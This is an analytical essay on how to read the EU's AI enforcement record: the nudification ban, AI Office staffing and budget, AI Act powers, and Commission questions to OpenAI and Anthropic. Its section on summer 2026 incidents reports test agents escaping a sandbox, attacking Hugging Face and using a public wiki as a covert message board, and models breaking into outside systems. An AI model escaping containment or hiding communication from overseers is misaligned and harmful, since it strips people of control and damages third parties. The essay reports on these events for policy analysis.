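On 2 December 2026, an EU ban began to apply to AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to The Brussels Times (2026), the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta that day about the availability of "nudification" apps on their services. The companies had to say what they had done to stop the apps from spreading and whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence. StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) lists the Meta services concerned as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta AI.

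| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 2 December 2026 |
| Authority | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Digital Services Act |
| Target and nationality | Google, Apple and Meta; all American |
| Type of risk | Sexual abuse through fake images; protection of minors |
| Step reached | Request for information; press accounts leave open whether it was binding |
| Trigger | First day of the AI Act ban, after a scandal over the chatbot Grok |
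| Outcome | None by early December 2026 |

The requests came under the Digital Services Act, which already governed the largest platforms. The new ban is in the AI Act, and national authorities and the AI Office will enforce it with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It would be easy, but wrong, to record the requests as the EU enforcing the ban on its first day.

The requests were still real enforcement. The Commission chose to use a legal power against named companies on the first possible day, and risked a quarrel with Washington. But Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos*, citing AFP, reports that the Commission also made clear that the requests were neither a finding of breach nor a penalty.

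The act scores low as evidence about severe AI risk because of the harm it addresses. In the European Parliament's announcement *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through, said that these apps affect real people, "overwhelmingly women", and exist to humiliate them. A government indifferent to severe risks may also want to prevent that harm. Suppose that 50% of governments committed to AI safety and 45% of uncommitted governments would send such requests in these circumstances. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which moves a neutral observer's estimate that the government is committed from 50% to 53%. These figures are again illustrative.

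One reason to put the ratio slightly above one is that the ban may teach regulators to assess AI safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers both tools made to produce such images and general tools that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Officials will therefore have to judge whether filters and refusal training work, and developers use the same methods to stop models from helping with weapons. The December requests do little to build this skill, since they were mainly about how shops and search engines control what they distribute.

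In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok's sexual images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That case concerns a different company and what its own tool produced, so it gets its own entry, at a higher step. But the observer should not treat the two cases as independent evidence, because they arose from the same public anger.

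The other act, the December 2026 request about the app stores, is harder to place. The Commission had already asked Apple and Google in October 2025 how their app stores dealt with nudification apps, among other harmful products, as hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025) reports. Both requests involved the same authority, law, app stores and harm. It seems best to treat them as one chain that was still at the request stage in December 2026, because counting them separately would make a repeated step look like growing activity.

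### Errors that recur

Filings and guidance are easy to mistake for enforcement because regulators issue them and they carry dates. Digital Policy Alert, a public database of digital regulation, made a similar mistake with China. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) describes a list of services that had completed their registration, but gives the status as "under investigation". The companies on the list had obtained what they applied for. Entries mislabeled this way usually name no breach and give no company a reason to appeal. The Commission's draft guidelines on the nudification ban, open for comment until January 2027, are not enforcement either.

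A record based on trust in press releases will be full of strong language about cases that never develop. Virkkunen promised on 2 December that the Commission would not hesitate to hold providers to account, but such a promise is easy to make. Commentary from lawyers needs the same caution. The article on Mondaq described the AI Office's first requests as showing "a willingness to scrutinise providers' compliance in practice", but firms that sell compliance advice have some interest in a strict regulator. The simplest check is to return to each entry after six months and fill in the outcome. Entries with no outcome after two such visits deserve a lower grade.

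The opposite error is to miss what regulators do in private. The AI Office treats complaints and whistleblowers' reports as confidential, and the Commission did not name the recipients of its first requests to AI developers. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2025* (2025) reports that Ireland's online regulator had been working through about 400 complaints under the Digital Services Act. Its commissioner, John Evans, spoke of significant activity behind the scenes, although there were no high-profile investigations. A large gap between complaints received and cases announced suggests that the list is missing something. The minutes of advisory bodies can help fill in the list. According to Uuk, for example, the AI Office reported on its enforcement work to the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026. But even an idle regulator can claim to be busy in private, so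 the claim alone should add almost nothing to the grade.

Comparisons between regulators often go wrong because some have had their powers longer than others. By early December 2026, the European Commission had been able to enforce the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms for more than three years, but the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models for only four months. A table of total cases would make the Commission look less determined to enforce the AI Act. If a ranking of regulators closely follows the age of their laws, it probably reflects time rather than commitment. It is fairer to compare the first four months under each law, or the number of cases per year since enforcement powers began, though a rate based on four months is very uncertain.

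### Public trackers

Policy trackers save weeks of searching, and Digital Policy Alert is among the broadest. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a Swiss non-profit, has run it since 2021, according to its *Our Story* page. It has recorded more than 16,000 policy changes in over 50 jurisdictions, including laws, guidance, enforcement actions and court rulings. Staff review each entry in two steps and link it to the official source, so an observer can check the classification.

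The database's reliance on official sources is also its main limit, since it cannot include investigations that no authority has acknowledged. Another limit is that it is designed to follow each policy through its life cycle as a series of events, so one law can produce many entries (Fritz and Giardini, 2025, *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026) lists eight dated events for the nudification ban, from the Council's first position in March 2026 to the day the ban began to apply, and none is an act of enforcement. Counting events by country would mostly measure how many stages each country's legislative process has.

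A narrower tracker can be better for European cases. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, records enforcement against the largest technology companies under the EU's privacy, platform and competition rules. Its *Methodology and glossary* describes fields close to the eight above and an identifier that links all the actions in one case, so a user can apply the rule about counting once with a single filter. But the tracker classes requests for information as "informal actions" unless they come during formal proceedings, so a binding request made outside them falls in the same category as an investigator's first steps. The tracker also records the date of publication, which may be later than the date of the act. The think tank's *Enforcement initiative* lists its last update as 15 September 2026, so that version doesn't include the December requests.

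Other databases collect only texts. *Introducing AGORA* describes an archive of AI laws and policies that held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024, sorted by the risks they address and the methods they prescribe. The archive is useful for finding out what a government has enacted, but not whether anyone has applied the rules.

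## What the EU AI Office's staff and budget show

A new regulator has no enforcement record, but its hiring can be evidence of commitment long before it first writes to a developer. By the time the AI Office's powers began in August 2026, the European Commission had spent two years hiring the people who would use them.

Recruitment is a sunk cost, paid before anyone knows whether an enforcement case will arise, and salaries are installment costs that the government must pay every year. Staff are also harder to fake than a minister's promise of tough enforcement, because a team that can test whether a model helps someone design a pathogen takes years to assemble, and members of parliament can ask how many people are in it. Governments can still exaggerate by announcing posts that they never fill, or by moving officials into an old department with a new name.

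### Why staff may be a better guide than legal powers

In research on stock markets, La Porta and colleagues measured public enforcement of securities laws by the powers the law gave regulators, and found that it had little effect. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, instead measured each regulator's staff relative to the country's population and its budget relative to the size of the economy. Countries whose regulators had more staff and money by these measures had larger stock markets, more trading, more domestic companies on the exchange and more companies going public.

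The association held after Jackson and Roe allowed for disclosure rules and investors' ability to sue. In a direct comparison, staff and budgets were more strongly linked to market size than formal powers were. The two best-known indices of formal powers did not correlate with each other, so at least one of them probably did not measure well how strictly regulators worked. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) counts Jackson and Roe's paper among several that contradicted La Porta and colleagues.

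The result weakened when Jackson and Roe allowed for a few countries with unusually large influence on it, and staffing did not predict how widely company shares were held. Causation probably also runs both ways, because people who own shares vote for governments that protect them, and those governments then hire more regulators. Jackson and Roe could not separate the two effects with their data.

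That is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether regulators make markets grow, but it matters much less to a foreign observer judging a government's commitment. If voters' worry about fraud leads a government to hire investigators, the investigators are evidence of that worry. The paper's main lesson for AI is that the EU's legal powers, such as fines of 3% of turnover and access to source code, are a weak basis for ranking it above other governments until someone has counted the people who can use them.

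### Counting the people

The published counts differ because some cover the whole office and others only one or two of its units. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* that the office had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the total was more than 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In about June 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen told a Polish member of the Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, as Agence Europe reported.

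The most detailed count is in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A Commission official told her that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Two days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of 71 for these two units. But an AFP report in October, published by The New Indian Express as *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, put the whole office at around 125.

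| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act's rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| About June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI safety | Agence Europe |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 34 in regulation and compliance, 38 in AI safety | Soares |
| 1 August 2026 | Not given | 71 in the two units together | Politis |
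| 6 October 2026 | Around 125 | Not given | The New Indian Express |

The October figure is probably out of date. AFP may have taken it from the European Commission's page on the AI Office, which gives "more than 125". The office is unlikely to have lost twenty people in the two months after its powers began without anyone reporting it.

The smaller differences matter less, and may come from staff turnover or from whether officials count secondees and trainees. Stan gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, Soares gives 38 for AI safety, and Virkkunen said over 40. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, but she may have counted only one of the two units. A cautious observer could put the number of enforcement staff between 35 and 72.

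The regulation and compliance unit deals with the AI Act's rules in general, while the safety unit examines how the developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the safety unit, which has roughly a quarter of the office's staff, deals directly with severe risks. Virkkunen also says in the answer that most of the safety unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Their expertise is better evidence of commitment than the unit's size, because a government that only wanted to appear to regulate safety could fill the posts more cheaply with generalists.

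The other half of the office mostly works on things other than safety. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* describes a unit that follows investment, encourages companies to adopt AI and supports "AI factories" and real-world testing. A government with no interest in severe risks would want this unit too. Growth in the office's total staff is therefore weak evidence of a commitment to AI safety, and the total of 145 should not be used to compare safety regulators.

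Still, the enforcement staff has grown. If Voss counted roughly the same way as the Commission official, the number of people working on the AI Act rose from about 30 to 72 in nineteen months.

### Posts that nobody has filled yet

Announced hiring plans have been less reliable than headcounts. In autumn 2025 the office planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, but at the end of July 2026 it had 145. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 more staff to handle extra duties that the Commission wanted to move to Brussels. Bertuzzi also posted that €12 million would come from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. That would be a small but real sacrifice, since the money would otherwise have promoted the industry. The figure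 still needs confirmation from a budget document.

Fortune (2026) wrote on 31 July that the EU "is now expanding" the AI Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis likewise expected about 40 contract positions during 2027. A reader who relied on Fortune would have credited the office with over 50% more enforcement staff than it had, months before anyone new could start work. The 38 proposed posts are also easy to confuse with the 38 people who already worked in the safety unit.

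Proposed posts should be recorded only as proposals. They can count as stronger evidence of commitment if the Parliament and the member states approve the funding, and they should count as stronger still when the recruits arrive.

### Pay, procedure and the British comparison

Transformer attributes the slow hiring to several causes. Recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the pool of European AI specialists was very small and many of them moved to the United States or other European cities.

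The AI Office can be slow to fill senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the European Commission did not announce an appointment until late July 2026, just before its enforcement powers began. It chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems. The safety unit also had no head in autumn 2025, after the duties on general-purpose models had begun to apply.

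Transformer compares the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has no AI law to enforce. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It could hire people of almost any nationality and pay more than usual civil service rates. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its founders had deliberately kept it free of much government bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from the institute to the office.

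The institute also started with more money. It had £100 million and the AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. At the exchange rates Transformer used, the British sum was about two and a half times as large. That ratio is rough, because the article does not state how many years either amount covers and because it compares one country's research institute with an office that also writes guidance and promotes AI.

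The hiring problems are some evidence that severe AI risks were not an overriding priority in Brussels, though a government can care about a problem and still be bad at hiring. Pay scales and citizenship rules apply across the Commission, and officials in the AI Office did not choose them. But Britain's civil service also had its own pay scales, and the government made exceptions for its institute. The EU's institutions could have looked for a similar way around their rules, but had not done so by autumn 2025.

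### How many people would be enough

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The staff who count toward that target are the 38 people in the safety unit plus whatever part of the compliance unit works on general-purpose models, which comes to between 24% and 45% of the target. Using the office's total staff of 145 instead would make the EU seem much closer to the target than it is.

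Christoph doesn't give the workload behind the figure of 160, so the most useful way to test it is to work out what assumptions would produce it. The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, so national regulators cannot share this work (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for these models. In August 2026 the office wrote to more than 30 others that had not taken part in its informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the two groups don't overlap, the office supervises at least 57 providers. This estimate assumes that ten of them make models advanced enough to pose systemic risks, since Soares names eight large companies in her account of who signed the code and who didn't, and there are also Chinese developers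 such as DeepSeek.

| Assumption | Staff | Providers | Staff per provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units, all providers | 72 | 57 | 1.3 |
| Safety unit, advanced providers | 38 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Safety unit, with half its time on guidance and general work | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Safety unit with half of the 38 proposed posts | 57 | 10 | 5.7 |

Fewer than four people would have to read each advanced developer's safety documents, follow its new releases and test its models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. They could do this for one or two companies at a time if the other companies waited. Touzet similarly recommends that the office concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

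If each of the ten advanced developers needs a team of ten, each of the other 47 providers needs one official, and managers and support staff add 13 people, the total is 160. With teams of five it falls to 110, the size the two units would reach if the Commission filled all 38 proposed posts. Pour Demain's estimate is therefore plausible, but not the only plausible one. The dispute is about how many specialists it takes to check one frontier developer, and nobody has yet done this job under the AI Act for long enough to know.

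Other estimates come from people who were arguing for more staff. At the end of 2024, Voss asked for over 200 and compared the office with a British institute that then had more than 150. The AI Omnibus has since expanded the office's duties to include supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. If Pour Demain counted only the supervision of models, these tasks would require staff beyond the 160.

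### Expertise from outside

The AI Office can supplement its small staff with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before the powers began. The panel can send alerts that prompt a model evaluation, and it advises both the office and national authorities. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. On paper, the panel more than doubles the number of specialists available for the most advanced models. But its members may be busy with other work, and Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to evaluate such models even thinner than the office's own staff.

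The office has also looked for contractors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* covers a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for outside technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. That would pay one person at the top of the salary range Transformer quotes for about ninety years, before overheads. Contractors cost more per hour than officials, but hiring them need not involve the EU's citizenship rules for staff or months of recruitment. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

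Contracting work out makes headcount a less exact measure of what the office can do. Contracts are also easier to abandon than permanent posts, because they expire unless someone renews them. A tender is better evidence of commitment after it has produced an evaluation that the regulator used.

### What capacity cannot show

The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose political leaders can hold it back however good its staff are. According to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her commissioners had not decided by late September 2026 whether to step up regulation, because of the possible cost if other countries did not follow. Donald Trump publicly warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets. Brando Benifei, who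 led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, asked for more staff, but also for "political backing" and "operational independence", which more staff would not provide.

Foreign governments can also keep a capable regulator from doing its work. The EU waited months to test Mythos following American export control orders, and more staff would not have shortened the wait. An unnamed EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

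For these reasons, lacking capacity is stronger evidence against commitment than having it is for commitment. As an illustration, suppose that 80% of governments committed to AI safety would have at least 30 technical specialists in place when their regulator's powers began, and that 40% of uncommitted governments would too, because they wanted skills for cybersecurity or industrial policy. Having the specialists would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise an observer's estimate that the government is committed from 50% to 67%, while lacking them would have a ratio of one-third and lower the estimate from 50% to 25%. On these assumptions, the EU's safety unit is modest evidence that the EU is committed to AI safety.

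The scientific panel may help show whether an inactive AI Office lacks staff or permission to act. If the panel's experts formally warn of a danger in a particular model and the office does nothing for months, a staff shortage is a poor explanation, because the experts have already done part of the work and the Commission can appoint some of them to do the rest.

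## What the EU has done with its powers over general-purpose AI

Between August and early December 2026, the European Commission and its AI Office had their first chance to use the AI Act against companies that train general-purpose models. The Commission sent questions to more than 30 of these companies, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice about cyberattacks that their models had carried out. It announced no fines and no orders to change or withdraw a model.

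### Duties and powers

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. When enforcement began, the European Commission explained that each provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A company could meet all of these duties even if its model were very dangerous.

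Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity, but only for models with "systemic risk", which could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Providers must also attack these models to find weaknesses, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

The Act sets the threshold for these models at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training. According to the European Commission, a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies have done one. The Commission can move the threshold as the technology changes.

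The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider before giving such an order, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

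Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover for any large developer. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. If the maximum for these offences were lower, a company that had broken other rules could save money by withholding information.

The European Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, under procedural rules it adopted in July 2026. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. The requests it sent in 2026 therefore also gave it more time to impose a fine.

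### The timetable and the Omnibus

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers over providers of general-purpose models |
| 10 August 2026 | The procedural rules for evaluations and fines enter into force |
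| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" systems begins to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for systems classed by their use |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI built into regulated products |

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay of the high-risk rules to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the Omnibus only requires them to support the development of that understanding. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore not quite right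 to claim that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but this is weak evidence about European concern over severe risks, because those rules mainly cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Legislators could have used the same law to postpone the powers over general-purpose models, which were due to begin days later. They did not, which counts slightly in the EU's favour. However, the postponed rules would have burdened many European businesses, while the general-purpose rules fall mostly on American developers, so a government that only wanted to protect its own companies might have made the same choice.

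### The incidents of summer 2026

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents left the closed environment in which the company was testing them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Several hundred agents took part, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in internal software, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the tests, so the models had real internet access instead of working in a simulation. They got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

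OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, which is close to what people mean by loss of control, whereas Anthropic's models met no barrier and the main fault was how people had set up the test.

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

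Cornelißen reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Article 55 requires such reports "without undue delay". According to The Next Web, which Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it publicly. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. If it came late, OpenAI may have committed a breach that is much easier to prove than a failure to assess risk.

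### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it asked AI developers to detail their safety practices. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, which fits her account, but Mondaq's commentary gives 29 August, which is too late. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Virkkunen published that weekend.

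One of the two sets of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and whether they protect buildings and equipment as well as software. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

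The other set, about copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none.

Regnier said that more than 30 companies received requests about safety or copyright, while Euractiv and Mondaq give the same figure for the copyright requests alone. The Commission has not published how many companies received safety questions, so "more than 30" can't be used as a measure of its action on severe risks. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

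The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) links the requests to the summer's incidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not receive any in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Regnier said the Commission was "in close contact" with both companies but would not say whether they were on the list of recipients (Boursorama, 2026). KultureGeek counts two requests to each of them by December, and both were later questions about the hacks. The August round seems to have been aimed mostly at companies that had avoided informal contact, so it is weaker evidence that the Commission was responding to the attacks.

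### Were the requests voluntary or binding?

Article 91 of the AI Act required companies to answer the letters, even though they were titled "Simple request for information" and EU competition law lets a company decline to answer a "simple" request. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that requests "will become mandatory" once the powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. Mondaq also describes ignoring a request as grounds for a fine.

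TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Regnier also called them simple requests when he explained why he would not name the companies. He probably meant that the Commission had not accused anyone of a breach.

Euractiv's account suggests why the letters could be binding and still feel mild. A company that does not answer risks a fine for silence only after the Commission sends a second request. A false answer to the first request is riskier, because that request must warn of fines for incorrect or misleading information.

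### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission adopted tougher language before it took tougher action. At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier told the developers that it was "high time" to get their house in order, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The warning committed the Commission to little, since Regnier did not set a deadline or name a model.

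In October the Commission asked both companies about the attacks, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg. In November it asked a second round of questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, Uuk reports. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It was evidently concerned about more than the summer's hacks, because a model that its developer cannot monitor could cause much worse incidents later.

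According to the news agency AWP, Virkkunen suggested in October that industry warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing, and added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not sell it. She said the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that more capable models might later help develop biological weapons or fall into the hands of terrorists.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's article repeats Bloomberg's, so Bloomberg is still the only source for the plan. The plan belongs in the enforcement record as an unconfirmed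 report and should not yet affect the grade.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluation, corrective order or fine under the rules for general-purpose models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since about 10 September. The power to evaluate models under Article 92 belongs to the Commission, though, and the Commission has not claimed to be using it.

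### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Formal proceedings would face a legal problem, because the summer's attacks happened while the companies were testing their models. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of both.

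OpenAI and Anthropic could make a strong argument from this text. The word "any" leaves little room for exceptions, and the Act defines placing on the market as the first time a company makes a model available in the EU. If the Act regulated a developer's internal tests, the exclusion would mean very little. Legislators also had a reason for the exclusion, since researchers must be able to study a dangerous capability before anyone knows how to control it.

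The Commission could start from Article 55, which, as KultureGeek notes, requires providers to assess and reduce risks linked to the development of their models. That requirement would lose much of its meaning if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. Bloomberg's sources argued similarly that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be punishing a company for failing to foresee what its tests might do, and the tests themselves could remain lawful.

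The underlying dispute would be whether the duties apply to a company or to each of its models. If they apply to each model, a developer could sell one version in Europe under full supervision while testing the next version without any. If they apply to the company, a developer with a systemic-risk model on the European market would also have to manage the risks from the models it is preparing. The second reading stretches the text further, but it protects Europeans better, because a model that escapes during a test can attack a European hospital without ever having been on sale in Europe.

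An exception in Article 2(8) may help the Commission, because it brings testing "in real world conditions" under the Act even before release, and the agents attacked real systems that belonged to other people. The companies can reply that they intended a simulation. Legislators also probably had organised trials in mind, since the Act defines a plan for real-world testing as a document that sets out the objectives, the methods, and the places and people involved. But it would be odd if a company were better protected because its test reached the real world by accident.

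If a model in one of the tests was already available in Europe, the exclusion for work before release would not cover it. The Commission would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU, according to the news site heise, which Cornelißen cites.

The companies might also dispute whether the attacks were "serious incidents" that they had to report. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a software platform does not clearly fit this definition unless it caused serious damage or exposed personal data.

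Timing could also complicate a fine. The attack on Hugging Face came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI's duties already applied, but its lawyers could argue that the new penalty should not cover earlier conduct. The Commission might answer that an inadequate system of risk assessment is a continuing breach. Its procedural rules provide for such breaches, since the five-year limitation period for a fine begins only when the conduct stops.

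Formal proceedings would therefore be stronger evidence of commitment than in a simple case. An unwilling Commission could drop the matter by citing Article 2(8), and few people would blame it, while opening proceedings would mean accepting a real chance of losing in court. If the Commission does drop the matter on legal grounds, whether it then asks legislators to close the gap would also be evidence of its commitment.

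### Applying the three tests

The safety questions clearly concern severe risk, since a government worried about catastrophe would ask about model theft, cyberattacks by autonomous agents and models that their developers cannot monitor. The copyright questions protect authors and publishers, and a government that thought AI was harmless would have the same reason to ask them. The August round therefore needs two entries in the record. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic need only one more, because both rounds were about the same incidents.

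The record is weaker evidence of commitment in terms of who bears the burden. The only companies confirmed to have received the safety questions are American. France's Mistral also develops general-purpose models, but it did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. European firms seem to have borne little of the burden so far, and some could gain if the rules slowed their American competitors.

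Enforcement does carry a political risk for Europe. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal probes to increase the tension. But requests for information, sent without publicity and described as simple, seem designed to keep this risk low.

The timing of the reported plan may also have made it less politically risky. Uuk summarises a Financial Times article reporting that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. The Commission may have been waiting for the election result, or only for the companies' replies, which arrived in the same month. A later observer should ask whether the Commission would have opened the same case while Trump's party still controlled Congress.

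No law required the Commission to send these questions. Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the Commission has not attributed the questions to any complaint. It chose to act, although press coverage had put it under pressure to do so. After AI agents had attacked a major platform, even a commissioner who cared only about her reputation would have found it hard to justify leaving the EU's new powers unused. The question about models becoming harder to monitor is the best evidence that the Commission used its own discretion, because few voters were asking about that.

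Suppose 80% of governments committed to AI safety would have sent the safety questions in these circumstances, and 50% of uncommitted ones would have too. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which would raise an observer's estimate that the EU is committed from 50% to about 62%. Suppose also that, after sending such questions, 50% of committed governments but only 15% of uncommitted ones would open proceedings on disputed legal ground. The likelihood ratio for that step would be about 3.3. These figures are illustrative, but most readers would probably agree that opening the proceedings is stronger evidence of commitment than sending the questions.

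### Calls for tougher enforcement

In an open letter to the heads of EU governments, which Uuk summarises, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for full enforcement of the rules on the most advanced models. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with the full range of enforcement steps, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They argue that the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack skills in 2026 and that AI systems which had escaped control attacked European IT systems.

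The campaigners' request needs some care, because the Act does not require the Commission to use every enforcement step. If OpenAI and Anthropic answered honestly and fixed the faults, an order or a fine might achieve little beyond deterring other companies. The campaigners have a stronger case if the replies were evasive or if the companies had the same kind of accident again.

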